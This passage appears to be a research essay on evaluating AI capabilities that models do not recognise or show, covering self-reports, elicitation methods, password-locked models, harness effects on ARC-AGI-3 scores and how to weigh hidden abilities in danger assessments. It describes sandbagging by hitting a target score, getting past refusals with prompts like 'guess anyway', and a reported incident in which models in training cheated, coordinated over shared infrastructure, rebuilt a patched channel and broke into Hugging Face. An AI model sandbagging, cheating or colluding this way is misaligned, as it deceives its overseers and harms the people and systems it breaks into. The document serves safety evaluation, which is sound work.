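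However, a model might detect an injected concept without knowing what it can do, such as whether it can locate photographs. The experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) provide no evidence that models have a general mechanism for answering any question about their own thoughts.

### Whether encouragement improves performance

The document that helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B argued that AI introspection is possible. One possible explanation is that simply being told this was enough to help the model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested this by replacing the document with other texts. With the question in its original form, a cheerful text about gardening helped much less, so a positive tone doesn't explain the result.

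Confidence alone does not easily explain the other results. When the researchers asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed particularly salient, the model did best, at 84% accuracy, with meaningless filler text in place of the document. The accuracy of another model, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 75.2% to 37.9% after it read the document about introspection, below the 50% expected from guessing.

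An older study, *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025), added encouraging, challenging or critical remarks to a range of tasks. On nine difficult reasoning tasks, encouragement raised GPT-3.5's average score from 56.6% to 60.0%, while challenging remarks raised it to 58.4% and criticism to 58.5%. For LLaMA 2, challenging remarks worked best, and criticism did as well as encouragement.

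The researchers found that criticism lowered the models' ratings of their own ability, so it should have harmed performance if confidence were responsible for the improvement. Much of GPT-3.5's improvement came from a single task, tracking seven objects as they changed places. Without that task, challenging remarks and criticism made almost no difference, while encouragement added about two points. Encouragement may therefore help, but GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 are now very old models, and current ones may respond differently.

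The studies of encouragement mostly test whether it improves a model's performance on a task the model is already attempting, and the evidence that it does is weak. This is consistent with the photograph example, where the model had to be told to "guess anyway" before it would make any attempt.

### Whether a model is describing itself

When a model outputs "I can't tell from a picture", the statement might come from a general claim about chatbots, learned from text written when they couldn't interpret pictures, rather than from anything particular to that model.

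Researchers disagree about how far models can describe themselves. Binder and colleagues argued in *Looking Inward* (2024) that models can learn about themselves through introspection. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to have particular habits and argued that the models were aware of what they had learned.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, are much more sceptical. They asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine kinds of test, including whether they would give in when a user disagreed with them. The predictions were almost unrelated to what the models did (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But asking it to predict the behaviour of capable AI agents in general gave 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves matched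 its behaviour at least as well as its own predictions did.

These findings are about behaviour, and models may know more about their abilities than about their habits. Blandfort and Pawar also found that training a model on its own record could teach it to make some narrow predictions, but the training changed the behaviour that the model was supposed to predict, and the improvement didn't carry over well to other behaviour.

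Models' assessments of their own abilities are also unstable. In *Mirage of Mastery* (2025), models changed their answers about whether they could do a task in more than 45% of cases after researchers altered it slightly. The researchers suspect that models mistake remembering a solution for being able to do the task. If so, a model might also wrongly report that it can't solve a problem merely because the problem looks unfamiliar.

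### What self-reports are worth as evidence

The 1,000-task example shows how an evaluator could use a self-report. Before asking the model, the evaluator should put the chance that it can do a randomly chosen task at 40%. A "yes" from the model raises that to 50%, because about 350 of its 700 "yes" answers are right. A "no" lowers it to about 17%, because about 50 of its 300 "no" answers are wrong. In this example, a "no" is stronger evidence than a "yes" because the model is overconfident and answers "yes" to many tasks it can't do.

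A 17% chance is too high to ignore if the task is helping someone make a pathogen. Asking again in ten different ways might not reduce it much, since a model with a mistaken general belief about chatbots could give the same wrong answer each time.

The evaluator also can't assume that a miss rate measured on programming tasks applies to dangerous ones. Developers want models to attempt programming tasks and to refuse dangerous requests, so denials of dangerous capabilities may more often be stock replies than denials of programming ability. Barkan and colleagues suggest repeating their experiments on dangerous capabilities. Such a study would be more useful here if it reported misses separately from overconfidence.

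A model's confidence in particular answers may be a better guide to its ability than its general claims about that ability. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that models' ratings of their own skill at a task were comparatively unreliable predictors of how well they would do. But in many tasks, the models were more accurate on the individual cases where they gave more extreme probabilities. Similarly, a model might say that it is bad at working out where photographs were taken but be much surer of its correct guesses than of its wrong ones. An evaluator could discover this only by having the model guess.

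With the photographs, the evaluator has little reason to rely on a self-report, because running 100 pictures through the model takes little time. Self-reports are more useful when a proper test would take days and he has to decide what to test first. A capability may deserve earlier testing if the model's self-report includes it, but he shouldn't skip a test because the self-report indicates that the model lacks the capability.

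## How evaluators bring out capabilities that a model does not show

Telling the photograph model to guess was enough to bring out its ability. Evaluators have stronger methods for capabilities that are harder to bring out.

A model may fail to show a capability because it has not inferred what the evaluator wants, because it refuses, because it responds as if it can't do a task that it can do, or because it lacks something it needs, such as a tool or a record of its earlier work. The table starts with the methods that interfere least with the model. Matching methods to these obstacles is partly guesswork, because researchers usually report how much a method raised a score without establishing what had kept the score down.

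| Method | What the evaluator does | Obstacles it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording and worked examples | Changes the prompt | Ignorance of the task, false belief in inability, sometimes refusal |
| Repeated sampling | Asks many times and picks the best answer | Refusals and denials that vary from one try to the next |
| Tools and scaffolds | Adds software around the model | Lack of means, failure to consider an approach |
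| Version without refusal training | Tests a close relative of the released model | Refusal |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Trains the model on good answers | Ignorance of the task, refusal, false belief in inability |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards the model's own successes | The same three, if the model sometimes succeeds already |
| Changes to internal activations | Alters the network's activity while it runs | Refusal or denial, if researchers can find the pattern behind it |

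### Prompts and repeated attempts

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) mention an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. An evaluator who writes like a novice may therefore underestimate what an expert could get from the same model.

Worked examples can bring out the photograph model's capability, as telling it to guess can. They would spoil the test if they showed streets that also appeared in it.

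Prompting can bring out a lot of capability without any training. *NeuReasoner* (2026) describes a system that picks a style of reasoning for each step of a problem and prompts the model to use it. In several areas, models prompted this way matched or beat versions that their developers had trained to reason before answering. The system was less effective at changing how models dealt with risk and uncertainty. The people who built the system reported these results, but they suggest that failure after one plain prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

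Asking many times helps when a model only occasionally succeeds, or only occasionally makes an attempt. However, the user has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. A hacker knows at once when a program has opened a locked computer, so a model that works one time in 50 may be almost as useful to him as one that always works. A stalker whose model suggests 100 possible streets would have to go and look at them to find the right one. Evaluators should therefore credit a model with its best answer only if the user could tell which answer that was.

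### Tools, memory and the two-harness result

Other methods supply something the model lacks. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several, including access to a command line or the internet, scaffolds (software that leads a model through a task in stages), and set-ups in which copies of a model criticise each other's work. The institute cites research estimating that elicitation improves a model about as much as training it with five to 20 times as much computing power.

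A scaffold can also help a model that leaves a capability out of its plans. If the software made the photograph model list everything in an online profile before starting, the list would include the photographs.

The surrounding software can change a score enormously, as a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, ran Astra in two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what it can use and remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's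 *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize published the two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same day. The higher score also cost less to produce, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

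OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. As a result, Sol had to work out each game afresh on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its score suggested, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra support the explanation.

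The models lacked memory. The adapter gave Astra no information about how any game worked, so it seems to have removed an obstacle rather than supplied the skill. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models because every model plays under the same conditions. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's score on that same harness, which was 62.7%.

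An evaluator judging danger, by contrast, wants to know what somebody could get out of Astra. He should therefore be concerned with the higher score, because the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, according to TNW. Similarly, when ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code, Astra built search programs and planners for individual games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, since its human testers had no such tools. That difference matters when comparing Astra with people, but the results still count when judging danger, because a criminal would also have a computer.

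### Versions that do not refuse

A developer can let evaluators test a version of the model that never had refusal training, or switch off its safeguards, as AISI did for the Zero Energy network. Either approach is more reliable than using prompts to get past the released model's refusals. Greenblatt and colleagues note that people keep finding new ways around refusals, so the results evaluators get with known methods are only a lower bound on what the model can do.

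The version without refusals isn't quite the model the public will use, because the training it lacks may have changed other things too. It may also still mistakenly deny having a capability.

Fine-tuning may remove both refusals and stock denials. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying capabilities. It usually added a thin "wrapper" that made them seem to have changed, and a few steps of further training on a relevant task brought the original capabilities back. A little further training should also remove refusals and stock denials if they are wrappers of this kind, but the study used artificial tasks and is now old.

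### Models with planted abilities

Elicitation methods are hard to assess on ordinary models because nobody knows what abilities the methods have missed. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built models whose hidden abilities they knew. They trained each of these "password-locked" models to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the better performance without the password, using the model's score with the password as the benchmark.

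Their main experiments covered programming, mathematics, finding faults in code, and multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. On tasks that required long written answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a full worked solution gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

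When the researchers fine-tuned a model on 512 demonstrations from one locked area, its performance also recovered in the other locked areas, usually as much as if the demonstrations had covered them all, though this varied among the multiple-choice subjects. This recovery often occurred even when each area had its own password. The models seem to have learned something closer to "answer correctly" than to "answer biology questions correctly". Demonstrations from an area that the researchers had never locked were much less effective.

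This could help test for dangerous skills, because an evaluator might bring out a harmful skill with harmless demonstrations. For instance, they could fine-tune the photograph model on pictures of famous monuments and then test it on residential streets. But the result for unlocked areas suggests that if the model had never denied that it could recognise monuments, training on them might do little to improve its performance on streets.

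Poor demonstrations were a more serious limitation. When the researchers used a weaker model's answers as demonstrations, the locked model outperformed that model but never reached its own hidden level, however many answers they supplied. They thought this weakened the conclusions of an evaluation in which Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem will grow if models become better than any human at some dangerous task, because nobody will be able to write a good demonstration of it.

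Reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise good answers but no demonstrations. In one version, the researchers generated 640 answers, trained the model on the best 64, and repeated the process 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill at programming and at finding faults in code. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating one that was very bad at the subject. The method can reward only what the model already produces, so it fails if the model never produces a good answer. If a photograph model replied "I cannot tell" to every picture, for example, the evaluator would have to train it first on some rough demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues found that combining the two methods often worked faster than reinforcement learning alone.

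It isn't clear how far these results apply to capabilities that nobody has planted. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password is a very simple switch, and that a naturally hidden skill may be harder to bring out through training. In a small-scale experiment, models locked from the beginning of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which one team tried to identify deliberately underperforming models, also warns that password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock. That exercise involved only ten test models, so it can't show how often such methods would succeed.

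Researchers have since tried to build harder tests. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made models that resisted elicitation better than ordinary password-locked ones. Prompting still worked on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains that if almost any method can recover what a test model hides, a method's success shows only that the model hid it poorly. The test model must also still have the hidden ability, since otherwise there is nothing to recover.

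None of these experiments tests self-knowledge directly. A password-locked model performs badly without the password, regardless of how it answers questions about its abilities. Fine-tuning also removes several obstacles at once, because a demonstration shows the model the task and trains it to attempt it. If five examples bring out a skill, the evaluator learns that the model had it, but not whether ignorance, refusal or a mistaken denial had kept it from appearing earlier.

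### Changing the model's internal activity

A more direct approach is to alter the network's internal activity while it is answering. If researchers could find the pattern of activity that produces "I cannot tell", they could suppress only that pattern. Work on concept injection by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offers some hope, because they found the right answer inside a model that then gave the wrong one.

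Methods that examine or disturb a model's internals have produced weak results so far. In *The Elicitation Game*, adding patterns to the network's activity failed to bring out the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, where ordinary prompting succeeded. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports promising results from such methods, but the team tried several of them only after learning which models were underperforming. Those methods might have done less well without that knowledge.

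### Telling elicitation from teaching

Every stronger method of bringing out a capability raises the worry that the evaluator has added the skill himself. If he gives Maisy the combination to a safe and she opens it, he has tested only whether she can dial. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly hold that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. It is reasonable to ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but not to give it a French dictionary.

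Training is harder to judge than prompting, because nobody can read through it as they can read a prompt. The amount of data used is an imperfect guide to whether training taught the model a capability or brought out one it already had. If five labelled photographs from Peru make a model good at locating pictures of Norway, it can't have learned about Norway from them. But a single example can teach a model the combination of a safe, and Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of multiple-choice questions to bring out knowledge that was already in the model.

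The amount of computation is no better a guide to whether a model already had a skill. The reinforcement learning described above generated 32,000 programming answers to recover a skill that the model had from the start and that a single demonstration could often bring out.

A more promising idea is to limit how much the training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* describes experiments that adjusted only a few randomly chosen parameters, the numbers that training sets inside a network. Adjusting 10 to 100 of them produced up to half of the improvement that came from fine-tuning the whole model, and adjusting thousands to tens of thousands produced 95% of it. If each parameter holds 32 bits, 100 of them can store at most 3,200 bits, or about 400 characters of text. Knowledge of the world's streets wouldn't fit into that, so most of it must have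 been in the model already. However, 96 safe combinations would fit, so the limit doesn't rule out that the training taught the model something that short.

### Measuring what the model has absorbed

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring the information that a model takes from its training examples and can apply to new ones. Their measure depends on surprise, which is −log₂ *p* bits when the model assigns probability *p* to the correct answer. A probability of 1/2 gives one bit of surprise, and 1/8 gives three.

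The evaluator shows the model each training example, records its surprise at the correct answer, and only then lets it learn from the example. He adds up these figures. When training is over, he measures the model's average surprise on new examples, multiplies it by the number of training examples, and subtracts the result from his total. The difference is the excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = (total surprise during training) − (number of examples × average surprise afterwards)

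Suppose a model starts with three bits of surprise per example and ends with one. If it makes the whole improvement after one example, its surprise over four examples is 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6 bits. Subtracting the final one bit per example, or four bits in total, leaves an EDL of two bits. If the improvement is instead spread evenly over 1,000 examples, the total surprise is about 2,000 bits and the EDL is about 1,000. The model's starting and final performance are the same in both cases, but the evaluator seems to have elicited a skill in the first case and taught it in the second.

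A single example can have a large effect because it may only need to show the model which of its existing skills to use. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" could all be correct responses. One example shows which kind the evaluator wants. Learning a new skill usually takes more examples because the skill has many parts. If a model had to learn the road signs of 100 countries from pictures chosen at random, it would need about 519 pictures on average to see every country at least once.

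Elicitation and teaching should also look different as the evaluator adds data. With elicitation, the information the model absorbs per example falls from the start, because the early examples bring out most of the capability, while with teaching it may rise for a while as the model combines the parts of the skill. Donoway and colleagues warn that a model may also use its first few examples to learn how to format its answers, so evaluators should score only the answer itself.

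The best evidence for the measure comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew whether the model already had the skill. They taught a model a skill such as multiplication in one form before training it on the target task. After this preparation, training on the target task looked like elicitation rather than teaching, and the information it required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* reports the same contrast across several families of models and types of task, including arithmetic, science questions and reading comprehension.

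Even so, a small EDL doesn't prove that a capability was already present. The combination to Maisy's safe has ten digits, which is about 33 bits. By this measure, telling her the number would look like elicitation, although it supplies the one thing she was missing. Some dangerous knowledge may be similar, if a person needs only a single figure or ingredient to succeed. Donoway and colleagues don't discuss such a case, but they acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture meaning.

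EDL can also miss teaching that matters only occasionally. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule which saves bits on a small share of cases improves the average only in proportion to that share. If training saves ten bits on one question in 1,000, the average improvement is a hundredth of a bit, which an evaluator could easily overlook even if that question were the dangerous one. EDL also depends on the training method, and the researchers have so far worked it out only for training on demonstrations.

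### Whether reinforcement learning creates skills

Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), one side believes it only amplifies what a model could already do. The other side points to tests in which training improved pass@*k*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries. If training only made good answers more frequent, the untrained model should find the same answers given enough tries.

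*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* supports the view that training creates new abilities, by improving simple steps until the model can join them into long chains of reasoning. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will complete a ten-step problem about 0.6% of the time. If training raises its success at each step to 95%, it will complete the problem about 60% of the time, even though none of the steps is new.

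This seems to count as a new capability, unless some prompt or scaffold would have made the original model just as reliable. Calling it hidden in the original model merely because the steps were there would be misleading. But an evaluator should still tell the developer how close the original model was to having it.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the type of training doesn't determine whether it elicits a capability or creates one. Elicitation raises the probability of behaviour that the model could already reach, while creation extends what it can reach. Training on good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour that it would never have produced by itself, and reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its original behaviour may create no new capability. The distinction is sensible but has no natural boundary,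 because a language model usually gives even very strange text some tiny probability. Someone therefore has to decide how unlikely a behaviour can be before it counts as out of reach.

Evaluators can avoid some of these difficulties by testing whether the skill came from the help they gave the model. They can give the same prompt or training to a weaker model that is known to lack the skill. If the weaker model improves just as much, the help probably contained the skill. They can also test the original model on cases that the help couldn't have covered, such as streets in countries missing from the training pictures. Neither check is perfect (the weaker model may have hidden abilities of its own, for example), but both are more informative than counting examples.

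Whether a capability is latent or new also affects how much its discovery should worry a developer. Donoway and colleagues argue that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability, whereas teaching a model a new one takes more information and is a more predictable barrier. The difference is one of cost, though, since someone with a large budget and a copy of the model could do either.

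### Searching for capabilities nobody has thought of

All these methods require the evaluator to know what to look for. An evaluator who had never wondered whether the model could locate photographs would not have told it to guess. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, use one model to look for abilities in another. The "scientist" model invents a type of task and writes the code to set and score it, and the "subject" model attempts it. The scientist sees a sample of the collected tasks before inventing each new one, and keeps the new task only if it differs in an interesting way from those already in the collection.

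In the main experiment, GPT-4o filled both roles. After 5,000 rounds it had produced 1,330 distinct tasks, at about ten cents each. It solved a new logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. Human reviewers judged 92% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic marking, though it was slightly generous and less reliable on very difficult tasks. The lower reliability matters because the most dangerous capabilities are likely to involve difficult tasks.

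About 20% of the tasks that the scientist proposed were still new at the end of the search, so Lu and colleagues conclude that they hadn't found everything GPT-4o could do. Repeated searches produced similar collections, which they take as a sign that the method is stable, but it might also mean that each search missed the same things. A model that fails to account for a capability when it makes plans may also fail to account for it when it invents tests for itself. Using a different model as the scientist would reduce this risk, and Lu and colleagues also tried other pairings.

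Their method is better at finding abilities that nobody has asked about than at overcoming obstacles that keep a model from showing an ability. The subject reasons step by step but gets no fine-tuning, so if it answers every picture with "I cannot tell", the scientist will record a failure. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) builds on the same prompts and tells the scientist to look for surprising capabilities as well as failures. When a failure is surprising, an evaluator could reword the task or fine-tune the model in a second stage before accepting that the model can't do the task.

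### What a failed search shows

Evaluators can't try every set of conditions, so a failed search can't rule out a capability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that there may always be a better prompt that nobody has found.

Running more trials under the same conditions gives a more precise estimate of a model's success rate under those conditions, but almost no information about other conditions. If a model fails 300 out of 300 independent trials, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions is no more than about 1%. If ARC Prize had run Astra a thousand more times in the Standard harness, it would have had a more precise estimate of a score around 62.7%, but no indication that Astra could score 99.9% under other conditions.

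A failed search is some evidence that a model lacks a capability, and it is stronger evidence if the methods used would probably have found it. Evaluators can test their methods by planting a similar ability in a copy of the model, locking it so that the copy doesn't normally show it, and trying to recover it. Their failure to find a capability in the original model is weak evidence if they can't recover the planted one, and better evidence if they can, provided that the lock was hard to break.

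How hard evaluators should look for hidden capabilities depends partly on whom they are worried about. UK AISI compares its elicitation effort with the skills, knowledge and computing power of different kinds of malicious user. In a 2025 call for research proposals, Open Philanthropy wanted evaluations to set reliable upper limits on performance "within available budgets". It also said that measuring the human effort put into prompts and scaffolds was an unsolved problem. Without such a measure, two teams could both report finding nothing even if one had spent an afternoon looking and the other three months.

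A useful negative report on the photograph model would therefore give the prompts, the tools, the number of guesses, the amount of fine-tuning, and the time and money spent. A developer could then judge whether a stalker was likely to try harder. The report would also need an expiry date, because a new prompt or harness can bring out an ability long after the evaluators have finished.

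## When an unrecognised capability adds to danger

Suppose the evaluators have finished testing the photograph model and must tell the developer how dangerous it is. They could count its unrecognised ability in full, ignore it because the model doesn't recognise it, or give it partial weight.

### The argument for counting it in full

The case for counting all unrecognised capabilities can be put as three premises. This reconstruction draws partly on existing work.

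1. A dangerous-capability evaluation asks what would happen if somebody or something used the capability.
2. Using a capability doesn't require the model to recognise it.
3. Where recognition does matter, it can arrive after the evaluation.

If all three are true, the model's denial gives evaluators no reason to leave anything out.

The first premise is close to the heuristic of Shevlane and colleagues, which assumes misuse or misalignment. It also fits OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), under which staff decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and then separately whether the safeguards make severe harm unlikely enough. A model's denial that it has a capability doesn't affect whether it has reached the threshold. The denial could count as a safeguard, but the developer would have to defend it as one. In a safeguards report, for instance, a developer may claim that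 malicious users can't get the capability out of the model because it refuses and its refusals withstand attack. A denial would fail that test if a user could get past it by typing "guess anyway".

A developer who wants credit for an AI system's reply "I cannot tell" should probably list it among the safeguards, and should report how long it took someone to get past it.

The second premise is plainly true when a person directs the model, because the stalker supplies the plan and only needs the answer. It is also true of some accidents. If a customer asks the model to caption a friend's public album and it puts the right street name under each picture, it has given away an address without treating the task as locating anybody. But the premise is mostly false when a model acts on its own initiative, because a model that never considers the photographs can't choose to trace someone with them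 and could only stumble on the method.

So the argument needs the third premise to cover that route. Shevlane and colleagues want evaluation to continue after release, partly because they expect users to find new applications and new prompts. They also note that users, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a capability that a model lacks. Telling a model about a capability it already has should be easier, because it can take a single sentence, such as "you placed 80 of the last 100 photographs". A model can also find out in the middle of a long task, if it tries to place photographs as a last resort and a street sign confirms its guess. It may also learn of the capability in training, since articles about one model's skill with photographs can become training text for the next.

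Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show how such a discovery might spread. According to CSIS, models in training were given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and began using shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat. OpenAI noticed after an outage, patched the immediate holes and resumed training. Within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used while breaking into the AI company Hugging Face. The episode shows that models can find a use for their abilities that nobody assigned to them, and can find it again after the developer thinks it has fixed the problem. It isn't evidence that the models had underrated their abilities beforehand.

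Still, the premise is only that a model can come to recognise the capability. Some models may never do so, and what a model learns in one conversation is lost when the conversation ends, unless the product has a memory. The argument therefore establishes that evaluators should count the capability, but not that recognition makes no difference to the level of danger.

### Whether this would make every model dangerous

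With enough prompting, software and further training, people can get almost any capable model to do something alarming. If evaluators count everything obtained this way, they will rate every model dangerous, and the rating will no longer help developers decide which models need stronger safeguards. Developers will also spend money guarding against skills that appear only in a laboratory. This objection is serious because a failed search never fully rules a capability out, so evaluators could always say that somebody might find a way to elicit it.

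The limit has to be based on the effort and resources of a realistic attacker. OpenAI aims to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract from a model. Its evaluators use the strongest settings, a version that hardly ever refuses, and the best available scaffolds. They also fine-tune the model if the company is going to release its weights, the learned numbers that anyone could then retrain. The photograph model's ability is well within this limit, since an attacker only needs to type two words.

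A baseline also helps. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it enables something "net new", meaning something the same kind of actor couldn't have achieved at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons relative to a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Either baseline excludes much of what people could get from any chatbot, because a library would have provided it too. The choice of year matters, because help that the models of 2023 could already give might be new by OpenAI's baseline but not by Anthropic's.

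Counting only the capabilities that a model recognises would be much worse. Models in published tests tend to be overconfident, so their own lists of their skills would include many that they lack and omit some that they have.

### Whether obscurity protects anyone

Another argument against counting unrecognised capabilities is that a capability nobody would find adds little risk. The photograph model might guess only after a particular string of nonsense words that an evaluator found by accident. Treating this as an ability that every user can call on would exaggerate the danger, and publishing the finding might create a danger that hadn't existed. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a related argument about chemical, biological and cyber misuse of models that a company hosts itself. Small-scale misuse will probably happen and come to light before large-scale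 misuse, and the company can then withdraw the model. If so, developers don't need to discover every capability early.

Even a rarely seen ability can come to light when a product has many users. If one conversation in ten million brings out the ability, and the product handles 50 million conversations a day, it will appear about five times a day. Most of the people who see it will have no harmful purpose, and many won't notice anything odd. But if just one of them posts the conversation online, many others can learn about the ability.

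Withdrawing a model protects people only if they haven't already downloaded its weights. It also depends on harm growing gradually. OpenAI's framework tracks only capabilities whose severe harms people would feel immediately or could not remedy, and an early warning helps least with such harms. The commentary may still be right about attackers who practise on small targets first. In the stalking case, the company might act before thousands of people had used the trick, but too late to protect the first victim.

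Evaluators should give less weight to a capability the harder it is to find, and they can roughly judge that difficulty from their own search. An ability that a specialist team found only after months with privileged access should count for much less than one that appeared on the first afternoon, which should count almost in full.

### Whether a model can plan around what it does not recognise

The best argument against counting unrecognised capabilities is that a model plans less well when it misjudges what it can do. Barkan and colleagues give the example of an AI agent carrying out a cyberattack. A failed action can lead to detection, so an agent that can tell in advance which actions will fail is more dangerous than an equally skilled one that can't. They conclude that models' poor knowledge of their own abilities currently limits the risk from several kinds of misalignment, but warn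 that this knowledge could improve rapidly.

Barkan and colleagues give sandbagging as one example. To hit a target score on a test, a model has to know which questions it can answer. They expect an overconfident model to fall short of its target by enough for evaluators to notice. A model that underrates itself, which they don't discuss, should score above its target. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions but recognises only 40 of those 60, and it wants to score 30 to stay below some threshold. It deliberately gets ten of the 40 wrong and answers the other 90 questions as well as it can, expecting to get 30 right. It also gets right the 20 it didn't know it could answer, so it scores 50.

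A model's ignorance of its own abilities can make it worse at hiding them. This reduces the danger only when the model is pursuing an aim of its own, so it doesn't protect the person in the stalker's photographs.

It would also be awkward for a developer to rely on a model's ignorance of its own capabilities, because accurate self-knowledge makes models more useful and often safer. For example, a model that knows its limits can stop before it deletes the wrong files. Shevlane and colleagues list situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge about itself, as a dangerous capability in its own right. Their examples include knowing which company trained the model and who has administrative access, but knowing what it can do would also fit the description. On this approach, a model that can locate people has one dangerous capability, and a model that also knows it can do this has two.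 Shevlane and colleagues think the riskiest scenarios will combine several dangerous capabilities.

### Danger relative to an actor and an outcome

The CSIS guide takes a position between counting every capability and counting only those a model would use. It bases its assessment on how far a capability moves a particular actor towards a particular harmful outcome, which it pictures as a ladder leading to a gate. The rungs are the actor's expertise, money, materials and access, and the gate is the point at which the outcome becomes feasible for that actor. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, and AI can add others, but the actor can't reach the gate while any necessary rung is missing.

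CSIS wants evaluators to specify the outcome, the actor and what he already has, and the bottleneck the model eases. They should then measure the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise, note which human steps and physical obstacles remain, and ask whether the same capability helps defenders. For the photograph model, the outcome might be a stalker reaching his victim's home. The model identifies the street, but he still has to travel there and find the right house. The same capability could help the police find a missing person.

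CSIS doesn't discuss whether the model recognises its ability, but its account can cover this. To cause harm, a user may need to know that the model will answer if pressed, and only some users know that. A stalker who accepts the first "I cannot tell" will stop there, while one who has read that pressing works will keep going. CSIS also allows that the actor is sometimes the model itself. In that case, the model doesn't recognise its own skill, and that recognition may be the only thing it still needs to cause harm.

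Research on biology shows that an actor can gain one of the abilities needed to cause serious harm and still be far from able to cause it. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Because this is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities, a 20% success rate in the internet group would correspond to about 54% with the model. Yet a trial in which 153 people did laboratory work found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed the multistage process. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. But it suggests that novices' lack of laboratory skill may protect the public more than a model's doubts about its own knowledge of biology.

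There are two good objections to the actor-relative view. First, the verdict depends on which actors the evaluators consider. A developer who tests only novices may report little danger from a model that would supply the only thing a well-equipped laboratory still lacks. Second, actors change. Someone can buy equipment or hire an expert a year after the evaluation, which increases the danger even though the model is the same. CSIS accepts part of this, since it recommends testing novices, experts, organisations and states, and repeating the tests.

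Shevlane and colleagues avoid both problems by assuming misuse, but this treats some models as more dangerous than they are. The actor-relative view seems to be the better account of danger. Still, the cruder assumption of misuse may be the better rule for a company that sells to millions of strangers and can't know what they already have.

### Adding up the routes to harm

Much of this disagreement is about amounts, so it helps to use some invented numbers. The expected number of harmful successes is the number of attempts times the success rate, summed over the routes to harm.

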